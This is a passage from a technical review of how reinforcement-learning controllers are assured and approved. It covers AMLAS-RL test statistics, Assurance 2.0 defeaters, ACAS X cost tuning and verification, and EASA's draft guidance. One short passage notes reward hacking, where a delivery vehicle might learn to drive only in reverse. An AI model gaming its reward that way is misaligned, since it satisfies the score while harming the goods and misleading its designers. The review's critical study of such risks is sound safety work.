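AMLAS also does not establish that the system's safety requirements are correct. Its first argument pattern lists this as an assumption, and the evidence for it belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

Experience with reinforcement learning is still limited. Before the adaptation appeared, another team had applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were the hard part, where clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a robotic arm that learned in simulation to handle objects in the sealed boxes that nuclear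 sites use for radioactive material. The team built a physical copy of the workspace, including 3D-printed fuel pellets, and concluded that the safety case must justify the choice of simulator as well as its settings. They had yet to apply AMLAS more fully to the arm.

### The delivery vehicle's test results

AMLAS-RL uses the delivery vehicle as its worked example. The vehicle's three requirements are a success rate of at least 60 per cent, at most 20 unsafe steps per mission, and a collision in at most one mission in ten. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step.

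For their internal test, the developers ran 1,000 missions with everything in random positions. The verification team ran another 500 random missions, and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team used a further 5,000 missions to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's journeys.

| | Internal test | General verification | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
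|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests and the model, but failed the first two in the tests near the obstacle. They advised returning to stage 3 to reconsider the plans. The example ends there and does not include a retrained vehicle.

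The independent team's test therefore changed the decision. The developers had passed the vehicle, and more random missions would probably have led to another pass. But the figures support less than Imrie and colleagues conclude from them, in both directions.

With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 57 to 63 per cent. A vehicle with a true rate of 59 per cent would do at least this well nearly a quarter of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 60 per cent, the developers would have needed about 626 successes. The apparent failure near the obstacle is also uncertain. The vehicle succeeded in 57.6 per cent of 250 missions there, which gives an interval of about 51 to 64 per cent, so it may or may not meet the requirement.

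The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average, which can hide missions that exceed the limit. If three missions in four involved 21 unsafe steps and the rest involved none, the average would be only 15.75. The developers needed to count the missions with more than 20 unsafe steps. Near the obstacle, however, the average was 23.48, so at least one mission must have exceeded the limit.

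The collision requirement is the best supported. The interval around the collision rate of 7.56 per cent runs from about 6 to 9 per cent, comfortably below the 10 per cent limit. However, 7.56 per cent of 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions, so either the percentage or the number of missions must be slightly wrong. Near the obstacle, the interval runs from about 5 to 12 per cent, so the requirement remains unproven there.

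The mathematical model adds less than it seems to. Each state records whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, at the goal or in a collision, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimated the probability of each move between states from the 5,000 missions, then used the program PRISM to calculate the overall chance of success. But energy falls by one at every step, so each state can occur at only one step. If the model records energy exactly, its estimated probabilities reproduce how the 5,000 missions divided at each step, and the calculated chance of success is the share of those missions that succeeded. The 5,000 missions are a larger sample than the internal test, but the result is not a proof about the vehicle, and its interval of about 59 to 62 per cent includes values below the limit.

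If the model's states had included a count of unsafe steps, PRISM could have calculated the probability of exceeding 20, which cannot be determined from the averages.

### Looking for the cause in the training plan

In the internal test, a mission ended when the vehicle reached the goal, hit the obstacle or ran out of energy. About 60 per cent of missions reached the goal and 8 per cent ended in a collision, so about 32 per cent must have run out of energy. Successful missions took 89 steps on average, while those that ran out of energy lasted nearly three times as long.

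One possible cause is the training plan, which let runs last up to 500 steps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy would last in service. Imrie and colleagues chose this limit to give the vehicle more opportunity to explore. But the vehicle has no sensor for its remaining energy, and the reward for approaching the goal is the same on step 400 as on step 40, apart from any discounting. A vehicle that took 300 steps to reach the goal would therefore be logged as a success in training, even though in service it would run out of energy after 250.

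Nobody has shown that this caused the failures, but the developers could test it by training another vehicle with a limit of 250 steps and comparing the two. Before training, a reviewer could have raised the question by comparing the limit in the plan with the energy in the requirement.

The poor performance near the obstacle may also come from the training plan. The plan placed everything uniformly at random, so the vehicle started within 0.3 metres of the obstacle only by chance. This looks like a problem of balance, which the team could fix by starting more practice runs close to the obstacle. However, Imrie and colleagues do not explain why starting near the obstacle leads to more time in unsafe zones, which are separate from the obstacle. If the cause is that the penalty of 0.1 per unsafe step is too small, the team needs to change the reward in stage 4 as well as the plan in stage 3.

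Going back also makes the verification plan less useful. Once the developers know about the test near the obstacle, they can train for it, and a good result no longer shows how the vehicle handles difficulties the developers did not expect. The verification team therefore needs new scenarios for each round.

### Two slips in the printed formulas

The paper's reward formula subtracts the cost, but the costs are printed as −0.1 for an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number would reward the vehicle for entering unsafe zones and colliding. These values are described as penalties, so the minus signs are evidently a mistake.

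The formulas for PRISM have a similar problem. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as arrival at the goal, but then requires a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions and arrive in no more than 10 per cent. The results in the table make sense only if the two codes are swapped.

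These slips are in the text and do not show that anything was wrong with the trained vehicle. A reviewer of a real safety case should still inspect the files that the training program and the model checker used, because a swapped code there would lead the checker to verify the wrong property without reporting an error.

### A safety case written after development

Sivakumar's 2024 thesis instead presents a safety case for a finished controller on the QCar, a small model car made by Quanser. Another team had already trained the car by reinforcement learning to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights, alongside up to three other cars.

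Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis based on the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, which led to the goals of preventing collisions and unintended acceleration. The case uses only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, leaving out data, learning and verification because the developers had already finished that work. The result is ten documents and three GSN arguments.

One requirement is that the car avoid a collision at least 96 per cent of the time, and another is that it perform as expected in every situation it may meet within its operating environment. The evidence comes from the developers' own published results, in which the cars crossed safely in all four combinations of cautious and aggressive drivers. If each combination was run only once, four successes are compatible with a failure rate above 50 per cent, so they cannot support a figure of 96 per cent, let alone a claim about every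 situation.

The decision to skip three stages is also hard to defend, because the developers could have finished training without anyone having assured it. A reader would expect to learn from those stages how the car was rewarded, which drivers it encountered in training and whether anyone independent had tested it. The developers might have been able to supply some of those records, and a new team could have tested the finished car without any of them.

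A safety case written after training is still useful. A company that buys a trained controller cannot write one earlier, and a hazard analysis may reveal dangers that the developers overlooked. Sivakumar proposes a further phase, not yet carried out, in which after each change to the controller engineers would check which parts of the case need revision. But people who write requirements after training may be tempted to choose ones that the controller already meets.

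### Confirmation bias

A similar temptation exists even when the requirements come first. People who build an assurance case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and to read ambiguous evidence favourably. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this confirmation bias as a natural concern. In the delivery vehicle example, a success rate of 60.2 per cent is above 60 and an average of 15.94 steps is below 20, so someone hoping for a pass could easily read both results as passes.

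A tidy safety case diagram can hide weak evidence. Sivakumar asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to write safety cases for three systems. In one prompt for an X-ray scanner, Sivakumar stated that test and formal verification results were available but did not include them. Human raters found the resulting safety cases mostly reasonable, even though GPT-4 had never seen the evidence its claims relied on.

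Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to reduce the bias by replacing claims with questions. Their framework, SAFE-RL, keeps the tree structure of GSN. Its three main goals concern readiness for the real world, risk management and human control, and divide into ten smaller goals. The questions sit below these. One is whether the system has a way to detect unfamiliar situations, where a conventional case would state that it detects them. Users must support each answer with evidence or an explanation.

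Three specialists tried the framework on their own projects. The first, who worked on collision avoidance between drones, answered the question about unfamiliar situations by describing a statistical measure of how far new observations lie from the training data. The second, who worked on drone routes and battery use, admitted having no complete answer and described what might work if the drone could already detect anomalies. The second specialist might have had less room to admit this if the framework had asked for a claim that the system detects such situations, instead of asking a question. However, the published table marks this answer with a tick, the same mark it uses for the "yes" answers.

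The trial gives little evidence on whether questions work better than claims. Two of the three users were co-authors who had helped to revise the questions, and nobody wrote a conventional safety case for the same projects for comparison. The questions can also be leading. A developer can truthfully answer "yes" to whether a system includes a way to detect unfamiliar situations even if it misses most of them. The summaries of the ten smaller goals mention training scenarios, algorithms and constraints, but not the reward function.

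### Recording doubts and inviting challenge

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 keeps the claims but requires the case to include the reasons for doubting them, which they call defeaters. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, as when the claim sets a limit for each mission but the only evidence is an average. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the average of 23.48 unsafe steps near the obstacle.

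To find undercutting defeaters, they recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where c is the claim, e is the evidence, and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. Values near 1 indicate strong evidence, values near 0 indicate weak evidence, and negative values count against the claim.

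The delivery vehicle provides an example of each of the first two. Suppose a vehicle that meets the success requirement has a true success rate of 61 per cent, and one that does not has a rate of 59 per cent. The probability of exactly 602 successes in 1,000 missions is about 2.3 per cent for the first vehicle and 1.9 per cent for the second, which gives a value of only 0.08. A result of 76 collisions is about 200 times as likely at a true collision rate of 9 per cent as at 11 per cent, which gives a value of 0.99. The same 1,000 missions are therefore strong evidence that the vehicle meets the collision requirement, but almost no evidence that it meets the success requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually expect engineers to calculate these numbers, and think that rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough.

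They also want each step in the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the smaller claims are. Suppose a developer argues that the vehicle is safe because it meets three requirements. That follows only if the requirements cover every significant hazard, so the developer must add that as a claim and support it with evidence. Until there is evidence, the claim stays in the diagram as a visible gap.

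The developer must then deal with each doubt. Further analysis may show that it is unfounded, or a change to the system or the argument may remove it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that developers can also accept a doubt openly as a remaining risk, but that the case fails if the doubt is significant and they can neither remove nor reduce it. A list for the delivery vehicle might begin like this:

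| Claim | Doubt | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds in at least 60 per cent of missions. | The results fit a true rate of 59 per cent almost as well. | More missions, or a vehicle that passes by a wider margin |
| It never exceeds 20 unsafe steps. | The average near the obstacle is 23.48. | Retraining, then a count of missions above 20 |
| It hits the obstacle in at most one mission in ten. | All the tests took place in simulation. | Trials with a physical vehicle |
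| The three requirements cover the hazards. | The vehicle might learn to drive only in reverse, which could damage the goods. | A second hazard review |

Imrie and colleagues raise the last doubt, mentioning reversing as a possible result of reward hacking. They also plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for such records. The form describes the doubt, lists the parts of the argument it affects and names its source, which helps reviewers distinguish doubts based on observations from hypothetical ones. One doubt can affect many claims. For example, if the simulated wheels grip too well, the evidence for all three of the vehicle's performance requirements weakens.

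A list of defeaters, or doubts about an assurance case, can also be biased. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), confirmation bias and differences in expertise can make the search for defeaters superficial if engineers don't follow a systematic process. For example, developers could list dozens of doubts that they already know how to answer.

Outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they usually review only occasionally and towards the end, when changes are expensive. They suggest having a different team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier task than the developers because one strong defeater is enough. To refute the claim that the delivery vehicle never exceeds 20 unsafe steps, the team would need to find only one mission with 21. It would find such a mission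 much faster with access to the training plan, which shows that few practice runs started near the obstacle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further outside check, in which government bodies or accredited companies examine whether a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic.

Even a case that survives these challenges may justify less confidence than its individual claims suggest. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 more elaborate methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument, which found that all of them could produce implausible results.

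Assurance 2.0 has little evidence behind it. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and managers to use its ideas, but had not yet evaluated countercases in practice. Researchers could test it fairly by giving two groups the same learned controller with known faults. One group would write a conventional safety case, and the other would write a case with recorded doubts and a countercase. The researchers would then compare how many faults each group found.

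## How was a collision-avoidance system derived from a cost function approved?

The closest precedent for approving a learned controller is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned costs to unwanted events. A computer then used the model and costs to calculate the best advice for each situation, so engineers did not write the decision rules by hand.

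ACAS X's developers used dynamic programming rather than trial-and-error learning. Dynamic programming calculates the best action in every state of a known Markov decision process. The developers still had to turn safety requirements into numbers and convince regulators that the result was safe.

TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, is compulsory on large airliners and follows hand-written rules. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and chooses the mildest advisory that gives enough separation. The rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a version with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. TCAS also alerts too often. More than 80 per cent of its recorded alerts around busy US airports came during normal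 operations.

### From costs to a table

The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advice, such as "climb" or "do not descend". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a state with five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot takes a variable time to respond. The cost function assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a smaller cost to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

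The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision, where the cost of each state is known, and works backwards. For each state s and action a, it finds

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum covers all possible next states, and the minimum is the cost of the best action a′ in each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision has a cost of 10,000 and an alert has a cost of 100. If the risk of a near-collision is 2 per cent without an alert and 0.5 per cent after an alert to climb, the expected cost is 200 without the alert and 100 + 50 = 150 with it, so the system alerts. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 200, the expected cost with the alert rises to 250 and the system stays silent. As with the warehouse robot's penalty, designers can learn the resulting collision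 rate only by calculating the table and measuring the rate.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table may delay an alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because an early advisory might need reversing.

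In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it keeps several possible states with different weights. It computes the weighted average of the table's costs for each advisory across those states and chooses the advisory with the lowest average. It also adds some costs during flight, such as one that discourages descents near the ground.

### Tuning the costs

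Holland and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, went through nine versions of the table in fifteen months. They simulated each version, compared it with TCAS, listed its faults, and changed the costs that seemed to cause them.

The evaluators' main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They estimated this from millions of simulated encounters, using a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters to see how often each version would alert pilots, reverse its advice, or send an aircraft through the other's altitude.

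| Problem in early versions | Response | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS | A higher cost for a reversal, and an infinite cost for any further reversal | About two-thirds fewer |
| More climb and descend alerts than TCAS | A higher cost for alerts, and a new cost for advice far from the current vertical speed | 28 per cent fewer |
| 54 per cent more altitude crossings than TCAS | Tuning to favour crossings only in suitable encounters | 53 per cent fewer |

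In one encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent a near-collision. A large collision cost had not been enough to produce sensible advice. The infinite cost effectively prohibited an action, which dynamic programming can handle easily by choosing another.

Changing the costs could not fix every fault. An early version issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced this to the probabilistic model, which did not represent such approaches. The developers made a separate table for them.

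The final version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS. For every 1,000 encounters that would end in a near-collision without any system, there would be about 15 near-collisions with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. More than half of the 15 were new ones caused by ACAS X's advice. Holland and colleagues looked at these especially closely because a low overall ratio could hide them.

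They also reported 59 per cent fewer alerts, though another passage in the same paper gives 50 per cent. Both figures probably overstate the improvement. The recorded encounters had all triggered TCAS, so they could not show how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS did not. The team had also tuned the costs on the same recordings. ACAS X did worse on one measure, strengthening its initial advice 6 per cent more often than TCAS.

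The ACAS X team designed its cost function by trial and error, a method Knox and colleagues criticised in the design of driving rewards. But the team judged each version by measures separate from its costs, including measures of what pilots would accept. The table was also tested with a more complex model than the one used to calculate it, so testing could reveal mistakes in the simpler model.

### What the approval rested on

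RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). RTCA's committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The RTCA standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A, and the FAA's corresponding instructions to manufacturers are TSO-C219.

The standard sets out required performance and tests, and includes the decision logic as computer code. A manufacturer therefore builds a unit that implements this logic and shows that the unit complies with the standard, without choosing costs or running the optimisation. Installing the unit on a particular type of aircraft requires separate approval.

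Most of the evidence about collision risk came from simulation, totalling billions of flight hours according to *ACAS X*, a project page from the computing centre MGHPCC. During development, the team also flew 279 scripted encounters. Katz and colleagues explain that these flights helped to check the simulations, exposed performance problems and let pilots comment, but were not meant to prove a level of safety. Airline pilots then used the system on ordinary flights across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the early traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

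The approval therefore rested mainly on how the finished table behaved in simulation, with flight tests as a check. The design team used the costs to produce and correct the table. Katz and colleagues describe the team presenting safety and alerting results to the standards committees, and other groups evaluating the system independently. Katz and colleagues do not describe anyone accepting the cost values as evidence of safety.

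This supports the view that a regulator can judge a finished policy by its behaviour, but ACAS X had an easier target than many controllers. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, thanks to airspace design and air traffic control as well as collision avoidance. ACAS X had to do better than TCAS once two aircraft were already dangerously close, not achieve that rate alone. Simulated near-collisions are common enough to make that comparison, though the simulations still depended on realistic models of pilots and traffic.

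### Checking the table against a proof

The development also included formal verification. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identified which advisories would be safe if both aircraft flew straight horizontally and the other aircraft kept a constant vertical speed.

Suppose a descending aircraft receives the advice "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration until the aircraft reaches that rate. On a graph of altitude against time, the lowest possible path is a parabola followed by a straight line. An intruder that stays far enough below this path cannot cause a near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with a theorem prover and expressed the safe region as a formula, so a program could check a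 table entry without simulating the flight.

The check covered 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. With a three-second pilot delay, about 2.3 per cent were counterexamples, meaning that the advice in the ACAS X table was not provably safe but some other advice was. This percentage is not a failure rate, because the check gave rare situations the same weight as common ones and assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. In many of the counterexamples, a later ACAS X advisory would have corrected the first.

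Some of the counterexamples revealed real faults. In one case, an aircraft was climbing through the other's altitude and would have passed safely, but the table's advisory was not to climb. If the pilot levelled off as instructed, a near-collision followed about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers then set out to improve. They also received other counterexamples to use in stress tests.

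Jeannin and colleagues discussed three broader remedies with the developers: adding to the optimisation a prohibitive cost for unsafe advice, adding such a cost during flight, or replacing unsafe advice just before it reached the pilot, which is essentially what a shield does.

The check assumed perfect sensors and covered only the points stored in the table, not the values ACAS X calculates between them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later relaxed the assumption about straight flight and proved conditions under which a collision-free manoeuvre always exists, even if the other aircraft manoeuvres independently.

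### Neural network copies of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for turns originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the values changed smoothly reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, but it had to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Ordinary training often changed which advisory scored best, so they penalised errors that favoured the wrong advisory more heavily. For turns, this raised agreement with the table from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

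The large network was too slow, so the researchers divided the job among 45 small ones. In simulation, the first set had a 25 per cent higher probability of a near-collision than the table. The networks had handled a sudden jump in the table's values poorly and had not learned to respond properly to the costs added during flight. After the researchers changed how they presented both in training, the probability fell to 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table, a difference that could be due to chance. Reversals remained more common with the networks, at 3.14 per cent against 2.70 per cent for the table. The intended logic was the same throughout, so the improvement came from better training.

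These networks became a standard test case for verification tools. One early tool, Reluplex, could prove statements such as "the network always alerts when an intruder is nearby", but such a proof covers only one decision at a time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters and found many near-collisions, even with perfect sensors and ideal manoeuvres. It could prove safety only in more limited scenarios.

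*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the widely used networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that did. Some disagreements may be harmless, since a gentle left turn in place of a sharp one counts as an error. But most states need no manoeuvre, so average accuracy would hide the lower agreement in states that do.

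Boniol and colleagues also checked ten properties from the Reluplex work on the tables themselves, and four failed on at least one of the five tables. These results do not necessarily contradict the original proofs, which covered only some of the 45 networks. But a property that fails on the reference table raises a question of validation, because engineers have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

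Their own method stores repeated patterns in the table only once. It reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory, which removes much of the reason for using a network to approximate the table. But it does not store the costs, so it cannot yet combine advice about several intruders.

### Trying EASA's draft guidance

The European regulator EASA has drafted guidance for machine learning in aviation. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, a thesis supervised at the German Aerospace Center, Werner (2025) applied part of this guidance to pyCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables.

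EASA wants developers to define the conditions in which the learned component must work, including the range and distribution of each input, but does not specify how to define them. Werner devised a procedure that starts with the system's users and purpose, describes its operating environment, divides its functions among components, and derives the input conditions for each network. The resulting definition was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use and met most of the requirements Werner had drawn from the selected EASA objectives.

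Those objectives were only a subset. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), which presents the same approach, acknowledges that meeting them is necessary but not sufficient for a complete assurance case. The procedure also does not examine the costs used to calculate the original table, so a network could satisfy it while reproducing bad advice from that table.

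The proposed fix for network errors in pyCASX is a "Safety Net", which keeps the original table entries wherever the network is unreliable. According to Boniol and colleagues, this raises the storage needed to at least 65 megabytes. The method works because the network's outputs can be compared with the correct answers in the table, but a controller trained directly by reinforcement learning has no such table.

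### Where the precedent stops

The ACAS X state is small because its designers compressed a three-dimensional encounter into a few variables. The delivery vehicle's controller receives 48 range readings. Even if each reading could take only two values, there would be about 281 trillion combinations, over 400 times as many as Jeannin and colleagues checked.

ACAS X also had an explicit probabilistic model. Dynamic programming always produces the same table from the same model, costs and grid, so when the developers changed a cost and reversals became less common, they knew the new cost was responsible. With reinforcement learning, the drop might have come from the random seed, the order of training or the choice of checkpoint. A regulator therefore has more reason to ask for training records for a controller trained this way than it did for ACAS X.

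The developers could look up any entry in the table and plot the table's advice for a whole class of encounters. They also had decades of experience with TCAS, a large archive of real alerts, and nine years to work between 2009, when formal research began, and when RTCA accepted the system. Few companies training a new robot have a comparable predecessor to measure it against.

Some researchers have used deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance because it does not require dividing the state into a grid. Katz and colleagues warn that these methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to produce safe logic.

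## What do standards and regulators ask for now?

ACAS X has its own standard, which includes the decision logic, but a company that trains a new aircraft controller by reinforcement learning has no comparable standard to follow. The most detailed aviation guidance on machine learning was written for networks that learn from labelled examples, and regulators are still extending it. The guidance does show what regulators already expect for requirements and training.

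### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot. Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet definitive. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply these objectives to individual projects through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle how the applicant will handle a novel feature.

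EASA's definition of learning assurance, quoted by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, adapts development assurance to data and training. Developers must plan systematic work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements and also handle inputs that were not in its training data.

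Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the diagram into a W. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Write the network's requirements, such as how accurately it must locate the runway, and define its operating domain, such as daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility.
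2. Collect and label images that cover this domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of performance.
4. Train the network, using the validation images to compare different versions.
5. Test the chosen version on the images set aside for testing.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
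7. Test the converted network against the requirements from step 1, first alone and then as part of the aircraft system.

EASA puts requirements first, so it already accepts that assurance needs them early. For training, developers must document the whole path from the raw data to the delivered network, so that an auditor can identify the data and training run behind each version. But they have to qualify the training software, which means showing that it is dependable, only if they use the training process as evidence that the network is safe. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would prefer developers to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed network that goes into the aircraft.

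This option is less useful for a learned controller. Developers can test the runway network on real photographs, which do not depend on the training software, but they usually test a drone controller in a simulator, often the one they trained it in. They then have to justify the simulator even if they claim nothing from the training.

Issue 02 also requires developers to explain how their choice of loss function, the formula that measures error during training, relates to the measures of performance. This is the closest the paper comes to requiring evidence about a reward. However, a reward function scores behaviour for which nobody has written down the correct answer, unlike a loss function for labelled images, which measures the distance from an answer already marked as correct. A reward function can therefore give a high score to behaviour the designers never wanted.

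Other parts of the guidance need a similar translation. The table compares the runway network with Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle.

| What EASA expects | Runway network | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled data | Someone has marked the runway in each image. | Nobody knows the correct wheel speeds for each situation. |
| Independent test data | Developers set images aside before training. | Each test mission unfolds differently depending on what the policy does. |
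| A link between the training formula and performance | Smaller errors in position mean better accuracy. | Penalties of 0.1 and 10 have to produce a policy that meets limits on unsafe steps and collisions. |
| A record of how each version arose | The record identifies the images and the training run. | The record must also identify the simulator and the reward. |

### What a generalisation bound shows

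EASA also wants a quantifiable generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than it did in development. In the simplest case, developers test a finished network on n independent new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the network is wrong on 5 per cent of 10,000 new images and δ is 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the developers can claim an error rate of at most 6.2 per cent. The images must come from the same mix of conditions in which the network will be used.

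For a controller, the independent examples are whole missions, because each step within a mission depends on the one before. A vehicle that gets stuck in an unsafe zone may record fifty bad steps from a single mistake. A thousand missions give a margin of 3.9 percentage points. If each mission lasted 100 steps, counting the steps as 100,000 independent examples would wrongly reduce the margin to 0.4 points.

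The general formula is also conservative. Adding its margin to the delivery vehicle's collision rate of 7.56 per cent gives an upper limit of about 11.4 per cent, above the permitted 10 per cent. The more precise calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives about 9 per cent, so the choice of formula can determine whether the same tests count as a pass.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct on every possible input. The argument is good for the objectives that require stable behaviour across the whole operating domain, including rare combinations of conditions. It is weaker for the generalisation bound, which is a statistical claim that statistical tests can support.

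### The 2025 proposal and Proposed Issue 03

EASA started to turn this guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation period, but comments closed in March 2026. By 10 September, according to AVweb, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

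The 2025 proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the proposal applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. It is left out for now because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms of the rulemaking task, bases the task on Issue 02.

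Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, added reinforcement learning to the guidance. It also covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and Level 3, or advanced automation (EASA, 2026). At Level 3, the responsible person may supervise from a distance or be absent. Level 3 is relevant to learned controllers because many of them act too often for a person to approve each action. The delivery vehicle, for instance, sets its wheel speeds at every step.

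EASA accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 and has said that a consolidation phase will follow. The paper is therefore draft guidance, two stages away from a binding rule. A company planning a learned controller can use it to prepare for talks with EASA, but cannot gain approval just by showing that it followed the paper.

EASA's other recent advice is still mostly about datasets. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. It suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants. Several would suit a learned controller, such as what the system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. However, the questions on training are about how the applicant selected, labelled and protected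 the datasets and whether the datasets are representative, and none is about a reward or a simulator.

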